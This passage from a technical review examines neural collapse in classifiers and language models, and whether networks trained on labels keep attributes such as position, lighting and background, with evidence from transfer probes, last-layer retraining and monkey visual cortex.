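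As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.08, $R^2$ rose from 0.236 to 0.770, and probe accuracy fell from 62.9% to 25.7% on car models and from 93.6% to 63.2% on flowers. From 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.5% or 77.6%, while $R^2$ rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and probe accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. More separation meant worse transfer even when the architecture, the form of the loss and ImageNet accuracy were nearly constant.

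Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, found a similar effect without using cosines. They made the class scores small at the start of training, which is equivalent to raising the temperature. They then probed the layers on a new dataset and measured how far the last layer's accuracy fell below the best layer's. For a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this gap grew from 5% to 50%.

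This isn't simply stronger neural collapse, though. In the same network, the rank of the class-score matrix, which counts the directions in which the scores vary noticeably, fell from 99 to 27. A simplex of 100 class means needs 99 directions, so these class means cannot have formed one. The loss of rank can't fully explain the worse transfer either. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank stayed at 9, as a simplex requires, and the shortfall still grew from 29% to 54%.

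### An entropy penalty and a frozen projector

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) split a network into an encoder, which computes general features, and a projector of two further layers before the final classifier. They aimed to keep the encoder from collapsing while letting the projector collapse.

To weaken collapse in the encoder, they added a penalty to the loss. With $\bar z_n$ for the encoder's feature vector of image $n$, scaled to length 1, the penalty over a batch of $N$ images is

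$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert\Big).$$

If two images of a class have almost the same features, the logarithm of the distance between those features is a large negative number, so the penalty becomes very large. Minimising the penalty spreads the features out, which raises an estimate of their entropy. To strengthen collapse in the projector, Harun and colleagues froze its weights in a simplex arrangement and scaled its output to a fixed length.

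The experiments used five architectures (VGG17, ResNet18, ResNet34 and two sizes of vision transformer), each trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The probes classified images from eight other datasets: aircraft, birds, flowers, pets, CIFAR-100, STL-10, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and NINCO, which contains objects that are not in ImageNet.

In all five architectures, the projector had a lower NC1 than the encoder and transferred worse. For VGG17, NC1 was 2.18 in the encoder and 0.39 in the projector, while the average probe error was 41.9% in the encoder and 66.4% in the projector. In the other four architectures, the projector's error was 11 to 15 points higher. The more collapsed projector was better at detecting images from outside the training classes. But the projector is also a later layer than the encoder, and Hermann and Lampinen found that nuisance attributes faded from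 layer to layer even in networks with random weights.

Comparing encoders with one another avoids this problem. Harun and colleagues changed one component of the VGG17 network at a time:

| VGG17 network | NC1 in encoder | Average probe error, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (penalty strength 0.05) | 2.18 | 41.9% |
| No entropy penalty | 1.31 | 44.6% |
| Penalty strength doubled | 2.86 | 42.6% |
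| Learnable projector instead of frozen | 13.95 | 39.4% |
| Batch normalization instead of group normalization | 1.40 | 52.0% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.6% |
| Final classifier frozen as a simplex | 3.79 | 57.4% |

As intended, the penalty raised NC1 from 1.31 to 2.18 and lowered the average error by 2.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from the flowers dataset, where the error fell by 12 points. On the other seven datasets, it fell by an average of 1.4 points. Doubling the penalty raised NC1 further but slightly increased the error.

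The rest of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that NC1 determines transfer. Squared error left NC1 almost unchanged and raised the probe error by 18 points. Freezing the final classifier made the encoder less collapsed and its probes much worse. Switching to batch normalization (which rescales activations using the other images in the batch) lowered NC1 about as much as removing the penalty did, but reduced accuracy by 10 points instead of 2.7. The rank correlation between NC1 and error over these seven networks is −0.21, but it would be strongly negative if less collapse meant better transfer.

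The projector is another counterexample. Adding the entropy penalty to the encoder also made the projector slightly less collapsed, raising its NC1 from 0.26 to 0.39, but the projector's probe error rose from 62.0% to 66.4%.

A separate experiment varied only the strength of the penalty, in VGG17 networks without a projector that were trained on ten classes. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, transfer improved greatly and steadily, with the average probe error falling from 77.8% to 65.0%, while the error on the original ten classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. But the penalty pushes every image away from its nearest neighbour, so it directly rewards any feature that distinguishes individual images, such as breed or lighting. The improvement in transfer could come from that reward rather than from the wider clusters themselves.

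The method's effect also varied by architecture. Compared with networks that had no projector or penalty, the encoder's probe error was 7.7 points lower in VGG17 and 1.7 points lower in ResNet18. In the smaller vision transformer, NC1 rose from 2.47 to 5.77, but the error hardly changed (52.7% and 52.6%).

### When collapse helps transfer

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that collapse explains why a new classifier on frozen features can learn new classes from only a few examples. Their measure of collapse for two classes, with feature means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and variances $\mathrm{Var}_1,\mathrm{Var}_2$, is

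$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2}{2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}.$$

A small $V$ makes learning easy. Suppose the two variances are equal and the classifier picks the nearer mean. To be misclassified, a feature vector must deviate from its own class mean by at least half the distance between the means. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most $4V$, or 4% when $V=0.01$. The classifier has to estimate the means from labelled examples, but five per class are plenty, because their average typically misses the true mean by only $\sqrt{V/5}$ of the distance between the means, or about 4.5% when $V=0.01$.

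Galanti and colleagues prove that if $V$ is small on the training images of two classes, it should also be small on new images of those classes, given enough training images. They extend this to classes the network has never seen, assuming the old and new classes are drawn at random from the same pool. Kothapalli points out that the guarantee also needs many training classes.

This is consistent with the results on car models because the classes come from a shared pool. A network that has learned to tell 80 animal species apart, while ignoring differences within each species, will probably do the same for 20 more species. But whether a photo was taken in daylight is a difference within species, which the training taught the network to ignore.

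In the two-dimensional example from the theory of partial collapse, the two classes start with $V=0.094$. When all variation within the classes shrinks a hundredfold, their $V$ falls by a factor of 10,000. For dogs on the left and dogs on the right, $V$ stays at 0.125, because the distance between the two groups shrinks along with their spread. If that distance shrinks ten times more than the spread, $V$ rises to 12.5. So collapse can make new classes much easier to learn from a few examples without making position any easier to learn, and it can even make position harder to learn.

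Studies can also disagree because they compute NC1 on different data. In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) computed it on images from a new task, grouped by that task's labels. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of data augmentation or adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network). Networks with a lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 gave more accurate probes on four new datasets. A low NC1 on new labels means that the frozen features already separate those labels, which makes this result less surprising.

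On the original training data, Li and colleagues found, like Kornblith and colleagues, that networks with more varied features within each class transferred better, but this held only up to a point. Random features also vary a great deal, and they transfer badly. A high NC1 on the training classes shows that features vary within each class, but that variation may be useless.

### Which settings produce collapse

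Two studies from 2026 describe the available ways to strengthen or weaken collapse in an experiment. Both measure the geometry of the features but not what probes can recover from them.

In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with six optimizers. They mainly compared Adam and AdamW, two common optimizers that rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

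Zhao and colleagues tested for full neural collapse by checking whether the final weight vectors add up to zero. The centred class means do, so the weight vectors must too if they line up with them. With cross-entropy, the gradients for the different classes also add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay steadily shrinks it. Adam rescales the gradients, so its updates no longer add up to zero. Under AdamW the sum grew during training instead of vanishing, and they conclude that AdamW doesn't produce neural collapse.

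That conclusion could mislead readers about nuisance attributes, because features trained with AdamW still contracted around their class means even though the weights didn't line up with them. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, NC1 fell by 97.2% with AdamW and by 99.5% with Adam. Among the runs in which each optimizer's weights lined up best with the class means, no optimizer had a lower NC1 than AdamW's 0.01. Harun and colleagues trained all their networks with AdamW, so they may have studied this partial form of collapse.

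*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) varied depth, width and activation function, and measured collapse by the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$. The choice of loss had a large effect on collapse. A five-layer ReLU network on MNIST classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but under cross-entropy the ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs. When Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the ratio fell below 0.01 at around epoch 300.

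Under this two-stage training, wider networks collapsed sooner, in 257 epochs with 1,024 units per layer and 383 with 128. Seven-layer networks took 340 epochs and five-layer networks took 297. Rupa judged networks of two or three layers by a looser threshold of 0.05, so their times don't show that shallower networks collapse faster. Collapse went furthest in networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, which got below 0.01. Networks with tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) met only the 0.05 threshold, and those with SiLU, another smooth function, levelled off just above it. Moderate weight decay sped up collapse, but too much prevented it.

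The average length of the feature vectors also shrank, from about 27 early in training to about 1.06 at collapse. This alone could make a probe with a fixed weight penalty do worse on the collapsed network.

### An experiment that would isolate collapse

Apart from the X-ray conditions, the probes in the transfer experiments predicted class labels from new datasets, which limits what the results show about nuisance attributes. Telling bird species apart takes colour, shape and fine texture together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these became harder to read, and it is even weaker evidence about position or lighting. The interventions also changed the loss, the normalization or the layers, not just NC1, and the VGG17 comparisons show how much those other changes can matter.

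A better experiment would use rendered images in which class, subclass, position and lighting vary independently. It could go as follows:

1. Train one network until it classifies the training images correctly, then make several copies. All copies start with the same features, so differences in early learning can't explain the results.
2. Continue training each copy with a different pressure on the variation within classes. Some copies would get a penalty on variation along the directions of the class means, others a penalty on variation at right angles to them, and others a reward for either kind.
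3. Change collapse in a second way that doesn't involve a penalty. Momentum (the carrying over of earlier gradient steps into later ones) is a good candidate, since Zhao and colleagues found two runs with different momentum that reached almost the same training loss but quite different collapse measures.
4. Compare only copies with similar accuracy on new images, and repeat everything from several random starting points.
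5. Fit the probes for subclass, position and lighting within each class, on images that no copy has trained on, and choose the probe's weight penalty separately for each copy.

Another control, which needs no training, shrinks every feature vector's deviation from its class mean in the least collapsed copy by the same factor, until the copy's NC1 matches that of the most collapsed copy. A well-tuned probe within a class should be exactly as accurate as before. If the copy that collapsed through training gives a lower accuracy at the same NC1, training has affected the attribute in some way beyond uniform shrinkage. If momentum and the penalties also give the same probe accuracy whenever they produce the same amount of collapse, collapse is the most likely cause of the lower accuracy. If they don't, the cause is something else the interventions changed.

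## How far networks collapse in ordinary training

Most networks that researchers probe have probably collapsed less than the ones in which Papyan and colleagues discovered neural collapse. They trained those networks unusually long on balanced classes and measured NC1 on the training images. Features within a class usually vary much more on new images, after training of normal length, or in language models.

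### Training images and new images

Researchers test a probe for position or lighting on images that the network has not seen. Training pulls the features of the training images toward their class means, but the features of new images can still vary widely within a class, even if those of every training image exactly match the class mean. A low NC1 on the training set therefore doesn't limit what the probe can recover.

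In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran define collapse separately for training inputs and new inputs. Train collapse means that the feature vector of each training input approaches the point for its class as training continues indefinitely. Weak test collapse means that the feature vector of every new input approaches one of the class points, possibly the wrong one, while strong test collapse requires it to approach the right one. Both definitions of test collapse must hold for a training set of any fixed size.

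Strong test collapse is unachievable in practice because it would require even a network trained on ten images to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible, since one could replace a trained network's feature vectors with a code for the class it predicts. But ordinary training is unlikely to map a continuous range of new images to a handful of points.

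Even the weak version would make most probes fail, because the features of a new image would show only which class point the image was mapped to. The subclass probes of Chen and colleagues did far better on test images than they could have from the coarse label alone, so the test features of those networks had clearly not collapsed.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNet201 and VGG11 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 for 80,000 steps, until the training loss was close to zero. They measured the variance within classes relative to the spread of the class means, in all directions. On the test images, this ratio did not become negligible for any combination of network and dataset, and it stayed well above its value on the training images. Even on the training images it was not always close to zero, for example with VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

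The two ratios can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the variance of a ResNet18's test features fell and the variance of its training features rose. A VGG11 on FashionMNIST behaved the same way. Hui and colleagues stopped each run at a fixed training loss, and they expect the training variance to reach zero eventually for any amount of data. Still, a network with a lower training NC1 than another may have less compact features for new images.

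Galanti and colleagues take the opposite view, that collapse does carry over to new samples. For their measure $V$, the variance of two classes relative to the squared distance between their means, they prove that with high probability

$$V_{\text{new}}\ \le\ (V_{\text{train}}+B)(1+A)^2 ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on how far averages over the training images differ from averages over all possible images. Both typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training images per class, the same rate as in the variance bound of Sakamoto and Sato. If the training features collapse completely, $V_{\text{train}}$ is zero and the bound is still $B(1+A)^2$. Longer training can't remove this remainder, but more data can.

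The two groups don't contradict each other, because Hui and colleagues keep training on a fixed training set, while Galanti and colleagues increase the size of the training set. Kothapalli calls collapse on test data entirely data-dependent. The measurements support something in between, where the features of new images cluster to some extent, and more tightly with more training data, but remain far from converging to a single point.

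### From layer to layer

Probes often read layers before the penultimate one, and collapse is weaker in those earlier layers. For *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG11, a ResNet18 and a plain network with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and trained with squared error well past zero training error. They then measured collapse on the training images after each fully connected or convolutional layer.

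In most cases NC1 fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, so the early layers did almost all of the grouping of images of the same class. The angles between class means, however, kept widening through the full depth of the network. The nearest-class-mean rule already reproduced the network's decisions at intermediate layers on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR100. CIFAR100 was also the exception for NC1, which was noisy and did not fall significantly over training.

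It would be a mistake to conclude that position or lighting disappears in the early layers. NC1 ignores variation at right angles to the class means, so an attribute encoded there could pass through the whole network without affecting the curve. Parker and colleagues also measured only training images. (Where particular attributes fade is a matter for probes at each layer, which later sections take up.)

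The levelling-off may also depend on the network. For deep linear networks, *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a geometric decline with no plateau, in which each layer reduces NC1 by the same factor and the total reduction depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, trained ResNets on image datasets for 350 epochs and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, on four two-class text tasks for 10 epochs. At each layer, they counted how often the class with the nearest mean differed from the network's final decision. These mismatches became less frequent in deeper layers, on both training and test data. This is weaker evidence of collapse than a low NC1, since a feature vector can be nearest to the right mean and still be far from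 it.

Layers also seem to collapse at different times. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the last hidden layer contracted first and furthest. The second layer followed later, and the first layer contracted least. They present this as a preliminary result from one small network, and they don't know whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse too. If the order holds more generally, stopping training early will leave the early layers least collapsed, and even the last hidden layer may not have collapsed much.

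### After a normal number of training steps

Long training with squared error can produce strong collapse. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained the same kind of six-layer plain network as Parker and colleagues for 300 epochs and averaged the results over ten runs. The last column below gives $s/r$, calculated from their final NC1, where $s$ is the spread of a class in one direction and $r$ is the distance from the class mean to the centre. For $C$ classes in a simplex with even spread, NC1 is $\frac{(C-1)^2}{C}(s/r)^2$, which gives the factor $\tfrac43$ in the earlier three-class example.

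| Dataset | NC1 before training | NC1 after training | Implied width $s/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 2.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 0.4% |

CIFAR-100, the exception in 2023, collapsed furthest here. All of these values describe training images.

Few people train this way for practical purposes. They more often take a pretrained network and fine-tune it for a short time. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured NC1 in such networks on four benchmarks, each of which has an attribute that correlates with the label:

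- **Waterbirds** has photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water.
- **CelebA** has photographs of celebrities with the label "blond" or "not blond". Blond men are rare.
- **CivilComments** has online comments with the label "toxic" or "not toxic". The label correlates with whether the comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion.
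- **MultiNLI** has pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words are more common in the contradictions.

A network can classify most examples correctly by relying on an attribute that correlates with the label, but it then fails on groups that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land. Last-layer retraining is a remedy that takes little compute. Researchers freeze the network and replace its final linear classifier with a new one trained on held-out data, ideally with all groups equally represented. The new classifier is effectively a linear probe for the target attribute, and it is often much more accurate on the worst-performing group.

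Suppose, for example, that the bird shifts the features by $+1$ (waterbird) or $-1$ (landbird) along one direction, and the background shifts them by $+1.5$ (water) or $-1.5$ (land) along another. A final layer that adds the two gives a waterbird on land the score $1-1.5=-0.5$ and misclassifies it as a landbird. Retraining that layer on balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the label, moves the background's weight towards zero and the score towards $+1$. So the features encode the background, which caused the original mistake, and they encode the bird separately, since retraining only the final layer corrects it.

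Retraining could not have succeeded if the features of new images had collapsed onto two points, because a linear classifier on two points can only keep the old decisions, reverse them or give every image the same label. Its success is evidence against even weak test collapse in these networks. It is weaker evidence that networks retain attributes such as lighting, because the background, unlike lighting, predicts the label in the training data, so encoding it helps the network fit those labels.

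Hill and colleagues first suspected that collapse explained why retraining helps. They hypothesized that training images collapse onto their class means, which the largest groups dominate, and that this biases the classifier. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so a new classifier trained on them could do better. To test this, they tracked NC1 while fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT on the two text benchmarks. NC1 fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

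They concluded that collapse happens after standard training, if at all, and that retraining helps mainly because the held-out data have a better balance of groups. Retraining on held-out data with the same group balance as the training data brought no significant gain.

The feature vectors have 100,352 entries for the ResNet-50 (2,048 channels at 49 image positions) and 98,304 for BERT on MultiNLI (768 entries for each of 128 tokens). Hill and colleagues therefore seem to have measured NC1 before the network condenses these features for the classifier, and its value could be different afterward.

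They also estimated NC1 from a few random vectors, because the exact matrices would take 150 gigabytes or more. The estimate averages $z^\top A z$ over random vectors $z$, which gives the trace of $A$ in expectation. With two classes, the matrix has rank one, and the standard deviation of the error from a single normally distributed $z$ is at least 1.4 times the true value. Averaging over ten vectors, as they did for the image benchmarks, reduces this to about 45% of the true value at best. Errors of that size could hide a moderate change but probably not the hundredfold falls in the table above.

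Networks trained from scratch can also stay far from collapse. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained plain networks of many widths and depths for 80 epochs on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In most of these networks, the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter stayed above 1, meaning that a typical feature vector was farther from its class mean than the class mean was from the overall mean. On test images, the nearest-class-mean rule reached at most 60–70% accuracy, against about 80% for the networks. The class means in the wide networks were still close to a simplex, so a simplex arrangement alone does not show that the classes have contracted.

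These networks used SiLU, the activation function that gave the weakest collapse in Rupa's comparison, and were trained for 80 epochs, less than a quarter as many as Papyan and colleagues used. Loss, activation function and training time all differ between this grid and the strongly collapsed networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. It does show that good classification doesn't guarantee collapse, so researchers have to measure collapse in each network they study.

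### Language models

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far (the context), and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse that next-token prediction violates.

1. A simplex ETF needs at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the number of entries in their feature vectors.
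2. The classes are very unequal. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a token follows a context 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
3. Similar or identical contexts can have different next tokens. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of them.
4. Most language models train for only a few epochs and never reach zero training error.

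Exact collapse is impossible when the same context can precede different tokens. Every copy of "Once upon a time" at the start of a text has the same feature vector, whether the next token is a comma or something else. If each class were a single point, the points for all these next tokens would have to coincide. Contexts with the same next token also need different feature vectors if that token is more likely after one context than another, because the final layer computes its probabilities from the feature vector alone.

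Wu and Papyan trained 230 small transformers, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories with 29,233 token classes. Larger models and longer training reduced within-class variability and spread the class means more evenly over a sphere. The means did not form a simplex, and the classifier's weight vectors did not line up with them. Wu and Papyan call full collapse highly improbable in this setting.

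Even the fall in variability is uncertain, because they divided $V$ by the squared distance between the class means, which $V$ had already been divided by once. Doubling all the features leaves $V$ unchanged but divides their measure by four. They also report that the class means were longer in wider models, so their measure could fall with width even if each class kept the same spread relative to the distances between classes.

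Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the same kind of measure produced a false trend with model size, covering two orders of magnitude, in an earlier version of that work. Abrahao replaced it with shares of the total variance, which don't depend on the length of the features, and applied them to 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In the second-to-last layer of 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance lay among contexts with the same next token. The share was 69% in GPT-2 XL, whose class means are nearly collinear. It showed no consistent trend with size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

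These shares mean that the variance within classes was about 4 to 10 times the variance between them. The cross-entropy networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained on ImageNet had a ratio of 1.87 by a similar measure. The models are small by the standards of 2026, but the data contain no evidence that larger ones would collapse.

Abrahao argues that this variance is stored context and not unfinished collapse, and supports the argument with a theorem about a category of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to $a$ when the next token is one of the two, let $\bar q$ be its average over contexts, and let $I$ be the information that the context carries about the choice. If the weight vectors of $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $R$ in length, the variance $D$ of the features within the category satisfies

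$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

For example, if half the contexts give $q=0.9$ and the other half give $q=0.1$, then $\bar q=0.5$, $I$ is 0.37 nats and $D$ is at least $1.47/R^2$. A model that uses context to choose between two tokens can't give all these contexts the same features.

However, the theorem doesn't explain the 79–91%. The variance $D$ includes the distance between the two tokens' mean features, so the bound can hold even if each token's features are a single point. In Abrahao's measurements, the spread of token means within a category followed $I$, but the variance within single tokens did not. This within-token variance may well encode other facts about the context, but only probes for those facts could establish that.

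Transformers can collapse on tasks where each context has exactly one correct next token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages of this kind. The simplest language has 800 contexts and eight labels. Each context consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape, and the correct token names the colour and shape together. Early in training, the features of red circles were more similar to those of red squares than to those of blue squares. After up to 10,000 epochs, the larger models had moved towards a simplex in which all labels are equally far apart, though traces of the initial grouping could remain in earlier layers.

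A probe could still recover colour from that simplex, because the label determines the colour. The identification number and the shade, which the label does not determine, are at risk of being lost.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis point out that long contexts in real text are almost always unique, so each one has a single next token in the training data, as in their artificial languages. A large enough model could memorise every continuation and, with enough repetition, collapse. Ordinary pretraining doesn't provide that repetition. A model that reads each text only once makes every prediction on a new input, so it has no already-seen examples on which to collapse. Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one epoch don't show train collapse at all.

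## Object position, pose and background in vision networks and visual cortex

In an experiment that Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo published in 2016, an object's position, size and rotation became easier to decode with each layer of a network trained only to categorize, and as training progressed. They also became easier to decode along the visual cortex of monkeys. Training a network to classify therefore doesn't suppress every attribute missing from the labels, although some, such as brightness and contrast, do seem to fade in late layers. Much of the conflict between studies comes from differences in what they measured and what they compared it with.

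### Position in monkey cortex and in a categorizing network

*Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation* (Yamins, 2017) describes the images and recordings. The 5,760 images show 64 objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each object appears in front of an unrelated photograph, so the background does not indicate the category. Position, size and pose vary little in 640 of the images, moderately in 2,560 and widely in the other 2,560.

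Researchers used electrode arrays to record from 296 sites in two areas of the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. The two areas were V4, a middle stage, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage. For each image, they counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, then averaged the counts over 25 to 50 repetitions. The averages for an image serve as its feature vector, and a linear probe can predict object position from them as it can from a network layer.

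*Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) summarizes results from Hong and colleagues, who found that probes on IT beat probes on V4 for every attribute they tried, including horizontal and vertical position, size, aspect ratio and rotation about three axes. V4 in turn beat a computer model of V1, the first cortical stage, on most of them. These results contradict the textbook expectation of a trade-off, in which neurons at later stages carry less information about where the object is because they respond to larger parts of the image and tolerate more change in the object.

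Hong and colleagues also estimated how many IT sites a probe would need to match human observers on the same task:

| Attribute | IT sites needed to match humans |
|---|---|
| Category | 773 ± 185 |
| Individual object | 496 ± 93 |
| Horizontal position | 1,414 ± 403 |
| Vertical position | 918 ± 309 |
| Size of the object in three dimensions | 401 ± 90 |
| Rotation, depending on the axis | 369 ± 115 to 1,932 ± 1,061 |

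Matching human performance took an estimated 700 or so IT sites on average across all 14 attributes, whereas most of the estimates for V4 lay between about a thousand and several million. These figures are extrapolations from only 296 recorded sites in both areas together, and they assume that accuracy keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of sites. The table can't rank attributes by how strongly IT encodes them, because human performance also differs between attributes. People may be poor at judging rotation, for example, in which case a probe needs few sites to match them. Averaging over repetitions also removes most of the noise. With single neurons and a single viewing, the estimate rises from 700 sites to about 350,000 neurons.

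The result most directly relevant to classifiers comes from a six-layer convolutional network trained to categorize photographs, with labels that did not record position. Hong and colleagues fitted probes to each layer, using the same test images as in the monkey experiment. Scores for position, size, rotation and category all rose from layer to layer. At the top layer, the score for horizontal position also rose during training, from roughly 0.7 to roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect. So position was already quite decodable early in training, and training on categories made it more so. Rotation remained hard to decode, with scores of at most about 0.35 for the axis shown.

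### Why a late layer can be better for position

A linear probe can do better on a late layer than on the pixels, even though the late layer can't hold more information.

Consider one row of pixels with a plain grey background, and let $b(x)$ be how much brighter than grey the pixel at coordinate $x$ is. A patch that is $w$ pixels wide, one unit brighter than the background and centred at $p$ gives

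$$\sum_x x\,b(x) = w\,p .$$

A weighted sum of the raw pixels, with weights $x/w$, therefore recovers the position exactly. If photographs replace the grey background, and the object is darker than its surroundings as often as it is brighter, the average brightness of a pixel is the same whether or not the object covers it. No pixel's brightness then correlates with the object's position, so the best linear probe predicts the same position for every image. A linear probe can recover the position again from a layer whose units respond to parts of the object whether they are darker or brighter than the background, because it can apply the weights $x/w$ to those responses instead of to pixel brightness.

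Hong and colleagues ran an easier version of this test with gratings, small striped patches on a plain grey background. They used probes to decode the patch's position and orientation. The order reversed, and the V1 model supported more accurate decoding than V4 or IT. Position is therefore a low-level attribute in simple images but not in cluttered ones, where locating an object requires separating it from the background. A network that learns to recognize objects in clutter has to do much of this separation anyway.

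### How many neurons a linear readout needs

Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, give a theory of how efficiently a population encodes an attribute such as position. Divide the attribute into $P$ values, for example five ranges of horizontal position. All the feature vectors that share one value form a cloud, which has some width because the object, its size and the background still vary. A weight vector $w$ is a successful readout if it satisfies

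$$\lvert\langle w,x\rangle-y^\mu\rvert\le\varepsilon$$

for every feature vector $x$ in every cloud, where $y^\mu$ is the value that belongs to cloud $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. The capacity is the largest ratio of $P$ to the number of neurons $N$ at which such a readout still exists. If each cloud is a single point and no error is allowed, the capacity is 1, because $N$ weights can fit $N$ independent points exactly.

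Wider clouds and clouds that extend in more directions lower the capacity. For spherical clouds of radius $R$ whose centres have length $r$, the width matters only through

$$R_{\text{equiv}}=\frac{R\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{r\sqrt{1-\psi}},$$

where $\psi$ is the correlation between the centres and $\gamma$ the correlation between the directions in which different clouds extend.

The formula implies that capacity stays the same when the features of a class shrink uniformly towards their mean, though Slatton and colleagues don't discuss this. If every feature vector's deviation from the class mean shrinks a hundredfold, so do the radius $R$ and $r\sqrt{1-\psi}$, the part of the centres that differs from one position to another, and their ratio doesn't change. Probe accuracy was likewise unaffected by uniform shrinkage in the earlier two-dimensional example.

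Slatton and colleagues applied the theory to recordings by projecting the feature vectors onto random subspaces and finding the smallest dimension in which a readout existed at least half the time. They used five ranges per attribute, with 15 images in each, and analysed each object category separately so that a probe could not exploit a link between position and category. Capacity rose from pixels to V4 to IT for size, horizontal position and vertical position.

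This supports the 2016 result but doesn't replicate it, because both analyses use the same monkey recordings. The capacity also measures how easily some readout can fit the recorded images, whereas the earlier probes were tested on predicting position for new images.

### Invariance and factorization

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (“Invariance”) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, found that IT populations are more sensitive than V4 populations to image scrambling, and better at discriminating objects despite changes in position, size and context. Invariance to position could produce this tolerance, but so could factorization, which would let a late stage recognize an object wherever it appears and still encode its position.

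Lindsey and Issa, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, put numbers on the two possibilities. For a scene parameter such as pose, let $\mathrm{var}_{\text{param}}$ be the variance of the features when only that parameter changes, and $\mathrm{var}_{\text{all}}$ the variance over all the images. Then

$$\text{invariance}=1-\frac{\mathrm{var}_{\text{param}}}{\mathrm{var}_{\text{all}}},\qquad
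\text{factorization}=1-\frac{\mathrm{var}_{\text{param}\,\mid\,\text{other}}}{\mathrm{var}_{\text{param}}}.$$

The numerator of the last fraction includes only the parameter's variance in the directions that encode the other scene parameters. To find these directions, Lindsey and Issa average the responses to each scene over the parameter of interest and take the principal components that explain 90% of the remaining variance.

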